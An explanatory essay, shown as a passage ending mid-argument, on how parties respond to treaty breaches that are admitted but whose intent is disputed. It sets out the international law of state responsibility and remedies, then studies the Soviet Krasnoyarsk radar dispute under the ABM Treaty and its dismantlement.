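# Responding to an admitted breach whose intent is disputed, in arms control and AI agreements

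## What an admitted but unresolved breach is, and what the law requires

A breach is admitted but unresolved when the responsible party acknowledges that it violated an agreement but still disagrees with the other parties about why the violation happened, how far it went or how to remedy it. The problem has long arisen in arms control, where governments promise not to have certain weapons or the facilities that produce them. It now also arises with artificial intelligence, in proposed limits between states and in AI companies' safety commitments.

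In an invented case, five states sign a treaty that forbids each of them to build a plant for reprocessing spent nuclear fuel. Reprocessing separates plutonium, which can be used in a reactor or a bomb, so the states send their fuel to one shared plant under international inspection. Some years later, satellite photographs show a new building in one of the five. That state's government admits that the building is a reprocessing plant, that it has run for eight months and that the treaty forbids it. The foreign minister says the state built it to save money because shipping fuel abroad had become expensive, and offers to switch it off. Two of the other four governments accept this explanation. The other two do not, and want the plant demolished, the plutonium handed over and inspectors in the country for ten years.

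### What an admission leaves open

After an event like this, the parties can disagree about the facts, their legal character, the intent behind them and the remedy. Here the government has conceded the legal character and some of the facts. Nobody outside the country yet knows how much plutonium the plant separated or whether a second plant exists. Intent and remedy are entirely unresolved.

Some governments admit only the facts of what they did and deny that they broke any rule. Hungary took roughly this position before the International Court of Justice after it refused to complete a system of dams on the Danube that it had agreed in 1977 to build with Czechoslovakia. Hungary pleaded necessity, but the Court found an unjustified breach. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), the standard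 statement of what a state owes after breaking an international rule, discusses this ruling among many others.

Other states admit the breach itself but dispute the remedy. In the *LaGrand* case, the United States admitted that it had failed to give the required consular notification when it detained German nationals, and it apologised. Germany also wanted assurances about the future, but the United States replied that formal assurances were unprecedented and that Germany was entitled only to the apology. So it matters whether a government has admitted the facts or admitted that its conduct was unlawful, and a report that a state "has admitted the violation" often leaves this unclear.

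Intent involves three questions. The first is knowledge, or whether the officials who approved the plant knew that the treaty forbade it. The second is purpose, or what the plant was for. The third is authority, or whether the head of government, a ministry or the army made the decision. The answer to one question does not settle the others. For example, an energy ministry might knowingly break the treaty only to save money, without telling the cabinet. The minister's explanation about shipping costs addresses only purpose, and does so incompletely, because a plant built to save money produces the same plutonium as one built for bombs.

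A court can sometimes infer knowledge from the circumstances. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it knew, or must have known, of mines in its waters and warned nobody. Purpose is harder to infer. In *Witness for the Prosecution* (2005), Edward Ifft, a former deputy director of the US On-Site Inspection Agency, wrote of Iran's nuclear programme that even with all the facts clear and agreed, Iran's intentions would remain central to finding a solution. He considered judging intentions harder than gathering or interpreting data.

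A denied breach needs different handling from an admitted one, because the parties are still arguing about the evidence or about what the treaty means. When anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk in 1979, officials blamed infected meat, and the dispute was over whether to believe them. Moscow eventually admitted violating the ban on biological weapons, and it also admitted a breach over a radar near Krasnoyarsk. A denied breach can therefore become an admitted one years later.

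An innocent discrepancy is a late declaration, a wrong figure, or a mistake by a field commander who misunderstood the rules. It may still be a legal breach, but there is no hidden purpose to dispute, and correcting the record is usually enough. Ifft thought such lapses were so common that many countries, including the United States, would be in violation under a zero-tolerance policy.

A state that openly withdraws from a treaty on the treaty's own terms is then free to do what the treaty had forbidden, though it is still responsible for breaches it committed while it was a party. Ifft recommends borrowing another option from civil litigation, a settlement in which the suspected party stops the activity but admits no guilt and accepts no punishment. The result is roughly the reverse of the invented case, because the conduct ends but nobody establishes what it was.

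### Responsibility without proof of intent

The International Law Commission is a body of jurists that the United Nations General Assembly elects to codify international law. When the Commission finished its Articles on State Responsibility in 2001, the Assembly received them cautiously, taking note of them and commending them to governments in language that Tams (2002) calls matter-of-fact. The Articles are not a treaty. The Commission described them as partly codification and partly "progressive development", and their authority comes largely from the judgments and state practice that the commentaries collect.

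Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Intent matters only if the rule itself requires a particular state of mind. Otherwise, the Commission wrote, "it is only the act of a State that matters, independently of any intention". The usual example of a rule that requires intent is the ban on genocide, because killings count as genocide only if the perpetrators mean to destroy a group in whole or in part. A ban on building a reprocessing plant has no such requirement, so the government in the invented case is responsible whether it wanted cheap fuel or bombs.

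Several other excuses also fail. The other parties do not have to prove that the plant harmed them, unless the treaty makes harm part of the breach. The breach stands even if national law allowed or required the plant. A cabinet also cannot disown what its energy ministry did by pointing out that the ministry is a separate body, because international law treats the state as a single legal person.

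An intention to break a rule is also not automatically a breach. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions but not preparations for them. Ifft explains that the United States wanted preparations left out because a state might prepare a test in order to cheat, or merely to be ready if it lawfully withdrew from the treaty.

Governments still argue so much about motive partly because it affects how serious the breach looks. In *Assessing Compliance with Arms Control Treaties* (2007), a report from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a group of experts held that parties should ignore no violation but should not treat all violations equally. The larger reason is that motive affects what the state will do next. A government that was only saving on freight has little reason to rebuild once somebody offers it cheaper shipping, whereas one that wanted plutonium for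 weapons still wants it after the plant is gone.

### What the wrongdoer owes

Under Article 29, a state responsible for a breach must still obey the rule it broke, and repairing the damage does not release it from that duty. It also takes on a few kinds of new duty, which correspond fairly well to the practical work of ending an arms control dispute.

| Duty | In the invented case | Practical counterpart |
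|---|---|---|
| Cessation (Article 30) | Stop reprocessing; remove the plant if its mere existence breaks the treaty | Dismantlement |
| Restitution (Article 35) | Return the situation to what it was, including the separated plutonium | Dismantlement |
| Satisfaction (Article 37) | Acknowledge the breach, express regret, inquire into who approved the plant | A fuller admission |
| Assurances and guarantees of non-repetition (Article 30) | Promise not to rebuild; accept measures that would make rebuilding difficult | Reassurance |

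Verification, which means gathering and judging evidence that a party is doing what it promised, has no row of its own because the Articles do not list it as a separate duty. The other parties need it to know whether cessation and restitution have taken place. If the wrongdoer agrees to lasting inspections, verification also becomes a guarantee in the legal sense. The International Law Commission distinguished assurances, which states normally give in words, from guarantees, which involve something more, such as preventive measures.

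The remaining remedy is compensation, the payment of money for measurable loss. It is of little use in arms control because, as the Commission noted, a breach may affect every party equally without causing any of them quantifiable damage.

The classic standard for reparation comes from the 1928 *Factory at Chorzów* case, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice held that the wrongdoer must as far as possible "wipe out all the consequences of the illegal act". However, a state need not make restitution to the extent that it is materially impossible or would impose a burden out of all proportion to the benefit of restitution over compensation. Political or administrative difficulty at home does not count as impossibility.

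Cessation, unlike restitution, has no proportionality limit, and this can decide how much a party may demand. If the treaty forbids *building* a plant, a party can argue that the breach continues as long as the plant stands, so removing it is cessation. If the treaty forbids only *operating* one, switching it off ends the breach, and demolition would be restitution, to which the owner may object on grounds of cost. The Commission accepted that the two duties can be hard to tell apart in practice. Drafters who want demolition after a violation would do well to forbid building the plant, not only operating it.

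A remedy can also become unavailable if the obligation expires before a tribunal rules. After the sinking of the ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland, France agreed with New Zealand in 1986 to keep two of its agents on the Pacific island of Hao for three years. The agents left early, and New Zealand demanded their return. The three years had run out by the time an arbitral tribunal ruled in 1990, so it held that there was no longer any obligation to enforce. It declared that France had breached the agreement and recommended that it pay two million dollars into a fund for friendly relations between the two peoples.

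An admission most directly serves the duty of satisfaction. Article 37 lists "an acknowledgement of the breach" first among its examples, alongside regret and formal apology, and the commentary adds an inquiry into causes and disciplinary action against those responsible. The wrongdoer need not accept a humiliating form of satisfaction. But satisfaction covers only injury that restitution and compensation cannot repair, and admitting a breach does not by itself end it or provide restitution.

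A state owes assurances only "if circumstances so require". The Commission chose that phrase with past abuses in mind. States ask for assurances when they think that restoring the earlier situation would not protect them enough. After repeated demonstrations against the American embassy in Moscow in 1964 and 1965, President Johnson told the Soviet government that regret and compensation were "no substitute for adequate protection". In *LaGrand* the Court held that an apology would not be enough where a foreigner had suffered long detention or a severe penalty without the required notification. It accepted that the programme of measures the United States had described met Germany's request for a general assurance. It also said that in future cases of that kind the United States must allow a review of the conviction and sentence, by means of its own choosing. The Court never explained the legal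 basis for a duty to give assurances, so there is some doubt about how firm the duty is.

### What the other parties may do

For most collective obligations, a state can claim the full range of remedies only if the breach specially injures it. Disarmament treaties are an exception, because each party keeps its promise only on condition that the others keep theirs. If a breach radically changes the position of all the other parties, Article 42 treats each of them as injured. In the invented case, all four could therefore claim in their own right, including the two that believe the explanation about shipping costs.

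The mildest response needs no legal justification. States may always be unfriendly within the law: they can withdraw voluntary aid, reduce diplomatic contact, or impose an embargo that no treaty forbids. Lawyers call this retorsion. A countermeasure goes further. It is an act that would be unlawful on its own, such as withholding performance of another treaty, and that becomes permissible because it answers a breach. The International Law Commission set these main conditions:

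- A breach must actually have occurred. A state that relies on its own assessment acts at its own risk, and commits a wrong itself if the assessment proves mistaken.
- The measure must aim at making the responsible state stop and repair. Punishment is not a permitted aim.
- The injured state must first demand compliance, announce its decision and offer to negotiate. It may skip the notice and the offer for urgent steps that preserve its rights, such as a temporary freeze on assets.
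- The measure must be commensurate with the injury and, as far as possible, reversible.
- It may not involve force or impair fundamental human rights, humanitarian protections, the inviolability of diplomats or an agreed procedure for settling the dispute.
- It must end once the wrongdoer has complied. It must pause if the breach has ceased and a court with power to bind both sides has the case, provided the wrongdoer takes part in good faith.

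A response can be proportionate without being exactly equivalent to the breach. When France stopped an American airline from switching to a different size of aircraft in London on flights from the US west coast, the United States suspended all Air France flights to Los Angeles. An arbitral tribunal allowed this because it thought the principle at stake mattered as well as the money lost. But when Hungary broke a treaty with Czechoslovakia over the Danube and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting the river, the International Court of Justice held that the diversion was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common resource.

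An admission removes much of the risk in the first condition, because a state that has conceded the breach can hardly deny it later. It may also leave the other states with less to press for. The Commission considered it "highly unlikely" that states could properly take countermeasures against a state that had ceased its wrongful act and offered compensation, merely because it withheld satisfaction, and it thought similar considerations applied to assurances. If the invented government pulled down its plant, surrendered the plutonium and still insisted that it had only wanted to save money, the two sceptical governments would have little lawful means of forcing it to change its explanation.

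Copying the violation is an especially doubtful response. A state taking countermeasures may suspend a different kind of obligation from the one that was breached, although suspending a closely related one is more likely to be proportionate. But a countermeasure only excuses breaking obligations owed to the wrongdoer. A sceptical state that built its own reprocessing plant would also be breaking its promise to the three parties that had done nothing wrong.

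Article 60 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since January 1980, separately governs leaving or suspending the treaty. It requires a *material* breach, which is either a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not allow or a violation of a rule essential to the treaty's "object or purpose". The second test depends on the importance of the rule, and Article 60 does not mention motive. Breaking the invented treaty's ban on national reprocessing plants would almost certainly qualify, since the treaty exists to impose that ban, but submitting a late report on fuel shipments would not.

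If one party to a treaty between two states commits a material breach, the other may terminate or suspend the treaty. The rules are stricter when a treaty has more parties. The other parties can terminate or suspend it by unanimous agreement, and a state specially affected by the breach can suspend it between itself and the wrongdoer. If the breach radically changes every party's position, any innocent party may suspend the treaty with respect to itself. The International Law Commission again gave a disarmament treaty as an example of this last case.

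A breach does not by itself end a treaty. In the Danube case, the Court held that the 1977 treaty remained in force despite continuing material breaches by both sides. Suspension may also be the wrong response for parties that want the rule to survive, and the Commission remarked that they may mainly want cessation and reparation instead. A treaty's own provisions on breach take precedence over Article 60, and special rules likewise take precedence over the Articles on State Responsibility. For example, members of the World Trade Organization must get authorisation before they retaliate under its agreements.

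### Who decides

These rules depend on somebody having found a breach and judged its gravity. In arms control, a court seldom does this. Instead, one of several kinds of body does it, or sometimes nobody does.

*Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) describes how Washington and Moscow each collected their own evidence, chiefly by satellite and later also through data exchanges and inspections, and decided for themselves whether the other was complying. No independent organisation gathered data or ruled on disputes. The two sides met in bilateral commissions set up under their treaties, such as the Standing Consultative Commission, which served the 1972 agreements, and the Special Verification Commission of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Such a commission can clear up an ambiguity or work out a technical compromise,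 but it cannot impose a decision on either party. Podvig and Woolf conclude that success often depends on whether political leaders want the agreement to last.

Multilateral treaties often separate those who inspect from those who judge compliance. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear material, and its Board of Governors, made up of member states, decides whether to report non-compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an inspectorate and an Executive Council, and its conference of parties must bring particularly grave cases to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. Ifft thinks these bodies are well qualified to judge compliance, but he cautions that they may know enough to find a violation without knowing enough to certify that a state is complying, since inspectors may not have visited the relevant site. He also says that their decisions do not bind member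 states.

The Security Council can make binding decisions, but it is a political organ that acts on threats to peace and may choose not to act. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board reported North Korea to the Council in 2003, and the Council had taken no action when Ifft wrote two years later. A case before the Council also doesn't oblige states to suspend countermeasures, because the International Law Commission applied that requirement only to cases before courts and tribunals.

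Beneath all of these, each party judges for itself. The United States has insisted on this as a matter of principle, and it has the satellites and analysts to do it. Ifft asks how a country like Bolivia could reach an informed view on technical activities in Iran. Many smaller states rely on the international bodies instead. If the five states of the invented treaty had created no such body, the two that believe the foreign minister and the two that do not could disagree indefinitely. Each could lawfully set its own policy according to its own judgment, within the limits above.

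The law described so far also covers only the legal obligations of states. Governments make political commitments too, such as the European confidence-building measures known as the Vienna Documents, and GCSP's experts found that compliance with these can be as good as with a treaty. A company's published safety commitment falls even further outside this law, because a company is not a state. The Articles on State Responsibility can suggest questions to ask about such a commitment, but their duties do not bind the company.

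### The order of a response

The response begins by establishing which facts the party has admitted and whether it concedes that they amount to a breach. The other parties then judge intent, considering knowledge, purpose and authority separately, and decide how hard to respond, which depends partly on why states keep agreements. The next step is dismantlement, which removes what the breach gained. Verification of the remedy follows, along with whatever reassurance the others need about the future. Finally, the other parties decide whether to close the case or end the agreement.

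The sequence is flexible. The duty to stop does not depend on motive, so the other four governments can insist that the reprocessing plant shut down on the day of the admission, while they are still arguing about what it was for. Intent matters more to later decisions, above all how long the inspectors should stay.

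## The Krasnoyarsk radar: admitted and dismantled, its purpose never settled

In September 1989 Moscow promised to dismantle a giant radar in Siberia. A month later the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar violated a treaty with the United States, which Soviet officials had denied for six years. Its two main buildings came down over the next few years, but the two governments never agreed on what the radar was for. In *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018) compared four long disputes over violations, involving Weimar Germany, the Soviet Union, Iraq and North Korea, and found that only the radar dispute ended peacefully in compliance.

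### Why the location of a radar mattered

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, or ABM Treaty, limited the defences the United States and the Soviet Union could build against each other's long-range missiles. Article I forbade either country to defend its whole territory or to lay the base for such a defence.

A nationwide missile defence needs interceptor missiles, launchers and small radars to guide them. A government could make all of these in secret, store them and deploy them fairly fast. The defence also needs very large radars to find and follow incoming warheads. These were phased-array radars, fixed buildings with many small antennas on one face that steer the beam electronically. A Soviet one took five to seven years to build, in plain view of satellites. The large radars therefore determined the lead time, which is how long a country would need to build the forbidden defence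 from what the treaty let it keep. In September 1988 George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, told Shevardnadze that the limits on such radars were a sort of insurance policy, because the radars took so long to build that "we could see them coming", according to the State Department's *The Secretary's Meeting with Shevardnadze*.

Both countries wanted large radars for early warning of an attack, so negotiators could not ban them outright. An early-warning radar only has to detect incoming missiles, while a battle-management radar tracks the warheads and passes the data to the interceptors. One radar can do some of both jobs, so the treaty separated them by location. Under Article VI(b), any new early-warning radar had to stand on the edge of the national territory and face outward. A radar on the coast that faces the sea gives warning but cannot track a warhead that has flown past it.

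The rule left a gap by allowing large radars for tracking objects in space to be built anywhere. American negotiators had asked for the right to approve such radars, and then only for advance notice, but the Soviet side refused both.

### Discovery and the space-tracking story

In July 1983 American analysts spotted a large phased-array radar near Abalakovo, a village north of the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk. It stood about 760 kilometres from the nearest border, to the south, and faced north-east across Siberia. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984) described a receiver building that would apparently reach 86 metres and a smaller transmitter building 840 metres away. By comparing the site with similar radars, the analysts worked out that construction had begun two to two and a half years earlier, so the United States had lost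 at least two years of the notice it had counted on. Koch and colleagues point out that intelligence agencies had little reason to search that region for such a radar.

A few months later the Americans raised the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission, the treaty's joint body. Soviet delegates replied that the radar would track spacecraft, which the treaty allowed, and that nobody could judge its compliance until it was operating.

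American officials answered on technical grounds. The State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313* (1988), which contains Reagan's instructions for a later review of the treaty, lists their arguments. The antennas pointed at the horizon, where missiles first appear. The radar could not watch Soviet spacecraft entering orbit or landing, and it would detect satellites in medium and high orbits only occasionally. Other Soviet radars did that work better. Hardly anyone in Washington disagreed. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), recalls that Robert McNamara, George Kennan and other prominent supporters of arms control criticised the Kremlin in print.

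At least one Soviet official knew the story was false. Vitaly Katayev, deputy head of the Communist Party Central Committee's defence department, wrote an internal note about American accusations on 24 December 1986. In the translation published by the National Security Archive, he conceded that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI(b) because its antenna faced inland. He added that Moscow had given the Americans many explanations about space, which they disputed.

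In September 1987 the Soviet Union let three members of Congress see the site. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) reports that the party took over 1,000 photographs and that nobody tried to interfere. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* raised the possibility that the tour was a way to acknowledge a mistake without saying so. The congressmen concluded that the radar was ill-suited both to tracking spacecraft and to managing a missile defence. They took it for an early-warning radar, but argued that it did not yet violate the treaty because construction was at such an early stage. Accepting that argument would have defeated the purpose of the rule, since a state could then build for years and use up the lead time before anyone had grounds to object. Shultz later said the visit had only confirmed what the Americans already knew, that a large phased-array radar was being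 built there.

### Offers short of demolition

Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985. In private talks with the Americans, he and Shevardnadze seem to have dropped the space-tracking argument, and they made a series of offers instead.

The first, in October 1985, was a trade in which the Soviet Union would stop building at Krasnoyarsk if the United States stopped building large radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England. Moscow called the American radars violations because they stood outside American territory. Washington replied that it had had radars at both sites before the treaty, which allowed it to modernise them. Viktor Karpov, who ran arms control at the Soviet foreign ministry, had a reasonable answer. He told Shultz that none of the five radars at those sites in 1972 had been a phased-array radar, and that the new ones were far more powerful than the treaty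 allowed abroad. The trade would have left the Krasnoyarsk radar unfinished but intact, and Reagan instructed American negotiators to reject it.

In October 1987 Gorbachev told Shultz that construction would stop for a year. Shultz said that the United States would accept only dismantlement. It is not clear when work actually stopped. American officials were still describing a slowdown in August 1988, and the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* dated the halt to October 1988.

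The Soviet Union next offered to remove the radar's equipment. On 21 November 1987 six senior Soviet officials, including Shevardnadze, signed a memorandum on how to handle the dispute, available from the National Security Archive as *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*. They suggested that, as a last resort, Moscow could dismantle the equipment if both countries gave up for ten years their right to leave the ABM Treaty. Gorbachev made Reagan an offer of this kind at the Moscow summit in May 1988. It would have left the radar's buildings standing and kept Reagan in a treaty that prevented him from deploying the missile defence he was promoting through a research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative. Reagan told Gorbachev that he could not promise to stay in the treaty until the Soviet Union had corrected its violations of it.

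In September 1988 Gorbachev proposed turning the site into an international centre for peaceful space research. Shevardnadze pressed the idea on Shultz later that month, with some emotion according to the American notetakers. He said the Soviets would remove any parts that visiting scientists found to break the treaty, and he saw no reason to destroy a building that science could use. Shultz objected to keeping a large phased-array radar in the space centre, because the owner could easily convert it back, but he had no objection to the centre itself. Karpov also mentioned the option of replacing the transmitter antenna with a dish.

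Karpov was franker about the reasons over breakfast in New York on 27 September with William Burns, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The State Department's *Burns-Karpov Conversation, 27 September 1988* (1988) records him saying that the Soviet Union had spent "perhaps as much as a billion rubles" on the site. He said there was considerable opposition at home to dismantling any of it, and that the decision to build dated from Leonid Brezhnev's time. He now proposed removing the antenna face of the transmitter building, and thought the receiver was harmless without a transmitter. Burns asked how anyone could be sure that the Soviets would not quickly put the parts back. As a rule of thumb, Burns said, rebuilding the radar should take at least as long as building one there from scratch.

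### The two tests of September 1988

Two of Shultz's advisers put the same idea in writing at about this time. They were Paul Nitze, the president's special adviser on arms control, and James Timbie of the State Department. Nitze and Timbie, in *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, proposed two tests for any solution:

- It must eliminate the early-warning capability at the site.
- It must restore the lead time for building such a radar to what the negotiators had envisaged in 1972, so that nothing left standing would give the Soviet Union a head start.

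They used these to draw up a list of four structures for the Soviets to destroy: the transmitter antenna, the receiver antenna, and the building that carried each. The power supply and support structures could stay, and the Americans did not mind if the Soviets salvaged the electronics.

The second test explains why Washington kept refusing offers that sounded generous. Removing the electronics or one antenna would have disabled the radar, at least for a while, so those offers arguably passed the first test. They failed the second because leaving the buildings in place would have preserved years of work.

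The tests also showed that agreeing to "dismantle" the radar had settled little. Shultz told Shevardnadze that nothing with the physical characteristics of a large phased-array radar could remain, in whole or in part, and Shevardnadze replied, "We agree on this." The next day, according to a second memorandum, *The Secretary's Meeting with Shevardnadze*, their delegations could not agree on how much had to go. The Soviets wanted technical experts to decide what to remove once they knew what the space centre would do. Burns thought it unwise to give experts such a general instruction while the fundamental decisions were still open.

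Koch and colleagues describe the American position as steadfast. It was steadfast on the two buildings for as long as the Soviet Union existed, but it changed on a detail, the foundations. Reagan's instructions of August 1988 called for the Soviets to blow up the foundations as well. Nitze and Timbie left them off their list, and a November briefing paper for the incoming president, George H. W. Bush, included them again. By February 1990 American policy allowed the foundations to stay.

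### Two threats

The United States backed its demand with two threats. One was to declare the radar a material breach, which under treaty law would have entitled it to suspend or end the ABM Treaty. Before the treaty's five-yearly review in August 1988, a White House statement published by the Reagan Library (1988) demanded that the Soviets dismantle the radar "without further delay and without condition". It said the United States would have to consider declaring a material breach, and it told the Pentagon to lead the preparation of proportionate responses. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported that the week-long review in Geneva ended with the Soviets refusing to dismantle the radar. The U.S. government's *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) then repeated the threat.

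Reagan never declared the radar a material breach. The Office of the Secretary of Defense strongly favored the declaration, hoping it would prepare the way for ending the treaty, and the State Department opposed it just as strongly. On 18 January 1989, two days before he left office, Reagan wrote in his diary that he saw the radar as a serious breach but had no time left to change that to a "Material Breach". The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the transition to Bush quotes the entry.

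The other threat concerned the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or START, which the two countries were negotiating to cut long-range nuclear weapons. The Geneva statement said the radar's existence made such an agreement "impossible". Moscow had some reason to doubt the threat. In March 1987 Reagan had called compliance with past commitments an essential prerequisite for future agreements, but nine months later he signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles with the radar still standing.

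The START condition lasted longer. The Bush administration inherited it and relaxed it only in February 1990, after Moscow had admitted the breach and promised to demolish the radar. The administration did not make the change public. The United States would now sign a finished START treaty if the Soviets had fully accepted the American understanding of what they had to remove and had made reasonable progress in removing it. Bush and Gorbachev signed START in July 1991.

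Apart from these threats, the United States did surprisingly little. In May 1986 Reagan responded to Soviet violations in general by ceasing to observe the limits of SALT II, an arms treaty the United States had never ratified, and continuing with new weapons programmes. Koch and colleagues found no response aimed specifically at the radar and no evidence that senior officials considered economic sanctions.

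### The admission and the slow demolition

In September 1989 Gorbachev wrote to Bush that the Soviet Union would dismantle the radar without conditions. That month Shevardnadze met the new secretary of state, James Baker, at Jackson Hole in Wyoming. According to Krepon, Shevardnadze told Baker that the radar was for early warning, and that the Soviets had built it where they did for convenience and to save money.

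The public admission came on 23 October, when Shevardnadze (1989) presented his ministry's review of foreign policy since 1985 in *Speech to the Plenary Session of the Supreme Soviet*. The Harvard Crimson (1989) quoted him as saying that the station, "the size of an Egyptian pyramid", violated the treaty. He thus conceded the breach as well as the facts. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that he called the station a strategic blunder, because it had endangered a treaty that Moscow wanted to keep and had made Washington wary of signing others. He probably also wanted to deprive supporters of the Strategic Defense Initiative of one of their arguments, as *And in Moscow*, an editorial in The Christian Science Monitor, suggested.

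Demolition took years. In February 1990 the American government reported that demolition had not started, although preparations "may have begun". A year later it was under way, but more slowly than Washington had hoped. When the Senate approved a treaty on conventional forces in Europe in November 1991, it warned that it would consider whether the radar was gone when it voted on START.

The Soviet Union broke up the following month and Russia inherited the site. In April 1992 the United States, citing the changed relationship between the two countries, agreed in principle to a Russian request to convert the radar into a furniture factory. The plan would have kept 30 to 40 per cent of the original buildings, which Washington had refused to consider while the Soviet Union existed. According to press reports in February 1993, the receiver building had been cut from nineteen storeys to five,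 and even less remained of the transmitter. By June 1994 Russia had sent no further information about the factory, and the American government knew of no conversion work. The American government's later public reports did not mention Krasnoyarsk. Commercial satellite photographs from 2017 show that the radar had completely disappeared.

The furniture factory was a concession on lead time by the strict standard of 1988, because large parts of both buildings would have stayed. The concession probably carried little risk, since keeping five storeys of a nineteen-storey receiver would not have saved much time for anyone who wanted to rebuild it, and the United States no longer faced the government it had suspected of wanting to do so.

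### What the radar was for

Most former Soviet officials say it was an early-warning radar in the wrong place. In a book that Krepon draws on, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, two Soviet experts who had worked on arms control, wrote that the planners considered Norilsk, in the far north, where a radar would have been legal. But Norilsk stood on permafrost and lacked the roads and railways needed, so a radar there would have been expensive to build and awkward to run. After much debate, the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, and the General Staff tipped the decision towards Krasnoyarsk, mainly for economic reasons. Former officials also say the government knew the site would violate the treaty, but expected the Americans to find the radar soon and dismiss it as a technical violation.

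The Central Intelligence Agency reached much the same conclusion in 1986. It found that the radar's main function was to detect and track ballistic missiles, and that the radar closed the last gap in the Soviet warning network. Hoffman notes that the agency's report, which stayed secret until 2000, also attributed the choice of site to transport and cost.

Defense Department officials dismissed the cost argument. They thought the Soviets had chosen the best site for battle management in combination with their other large radars. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, said that such radars were the foundation of any territorial defence. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* said the radar could become the "battle manager" for interceptors across much of Soviet Asia. The scientist Robert Jastrow, quoted in *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*,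 noted that it stood fairly close to a large field of Soviet missiles and thought its function "unmistakable". The Reagan administration never made the charge officially, saying only that Soviet activities taken together suggested the country might be preparing a nationwide defence.

On balance, the physical evidence suggests that the radar was built for early warning. The photographic analysts measured the tilt of its antennas at 20 degrees, the same as on other Soviet early-warning radars, whereas the battle-management radars around Moscow tilted at 25. The location is more ambiguous. According to the article that quoted Jastrow, a legal site on the north-eastern border could have given six more minutes' notice of an attack. Planners would not have given up those minutes lightly if they wanted the best possible warning, but they might have done so to get adequate warning as cheaply as possible.

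Analysts inside the American government were divided. Gordon (1986), in *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'*, reported on written answers that Robert Gates, then a senior CIA official, gave to Congress. Gates said analysts disagreed about how suitable such radars were for managing a missile defence. The radars could not move, an enemy could attack them directly, and nuclear explosions might black them out. His colleague Lawrence Gershwin testified that tracking data from the radar could feed a missile defence, but that this did not necessarily mean the Soviets intended to have one.

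Soviet documents on missile defence offer some support to each side. Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, shows that the large programme Moscow approved in July 1985 was for research and did not commit it to deploying anything. However, the programme aimed to have the technology ready by 1995 in case a multi-layered defence became necessary, the sort of hedge that worried the Pentagon. The government had also approved a system in 1978 to protect its main administrative centres and military sites, about a year before it reportedly decided to build the Krasnoyarsk radar, but none of this evidence ties the radar to a missile defence.

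Koch and colleagues expect the real reason to stay unknown and allow that the Soviet government may have wanted both benefits. Low-cost early warning is the likelier main purpose, given the tilt of the antennas and the CIA's finding. But a radar built for warning could still have been used for other purposes later, and the former officials who say the decision was made to save money were explaining their own government's violation.

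The United States could leave the radar's purpose unsettled because neither the legal finding nor the remedy depended on it. An early-warning radar in that location violated Article VI(b) whatever the motive for building it. The American demands concerned what the site could do and how soon the Soviets could restore it, so the radar could be dismantled without a Soviet admission about its purpose.

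### What the Soviet leaders knew

Shevardnadze's speech also addressed how long the Soviet leadership took to learn the facts about the radar. According to The Harvard Crimson, he said Gorbachev's government had needed four years to determine that the radar's location violated the treaty. Hoffman quotes a vaguer statement, that the leadership took "some time" to learn "the whole truth and the history about the station".

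The four-year account is very hard to believe, and Koch and colleagues say it "begs belief". Washington had publicly accused the Soviet Union in January 1984, more than a year before Gorbachev took office, and repeatedly raised the matter with his government once he did. Nobody needed secret information to see the problem, because Article VI(b) is one sentence long and a map showed where the radar stood and which way it faced. The only possible defence was that the radar was for space tracking, and Gorbachev and Shevardnadze had apparently stopped using that defence in private years before the speech.

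Hoffman calls it dubious because Shevardnadze had signed the memorandum of November 1987. The memorandum is good evidence. It shows that two years before his speech Shevardnadze knew exactly what the Americans were alleging and was willing to bargain away the equipment, but not that he privately accepted the charge. The text puts "violations" in quotation marks and contains no admission. Katayev accepted the charge in his note of 1986, but he was writing for his superiors in the party's defence department, not for the foreign minister.

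The weaker version of the claim may well be true. New leaders could have taken a long time to find out who had rejected Norilsk and why.

Shevardnadze also tried to blame the military for the decision. According to the account that Koch and colleagues follow, the defence ministry, the radio-electronics ministry and the government's Military-Industrial Commission proposed the site together. The Politburo, the country's highest political body, approved it, and Andrei Gromyko, then foreign minister, knew about the project throughout. It is therefore fairly clear that the state's political leaders made the decision, even if the generals had pushed for it.

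### Why Moscow gave way

Koch and colleagues give most of the credit to American firmness and put Gorbachev's arrival second. The order of events suggests that neither would have been enough alone. From 1983 to early 1985, the Reagan administration pressed its charge with Gorbachev's predecessors, who offered only the space-tracking story. From 1985 to 1988, Gorbachev badly wanted better relations but still tried to save as much of the radar as he could. He first offered a freeze, then the removal of equipment, and then the conversion of the site. If Washington had accepted any of these offers, the buildings would probably have survived.

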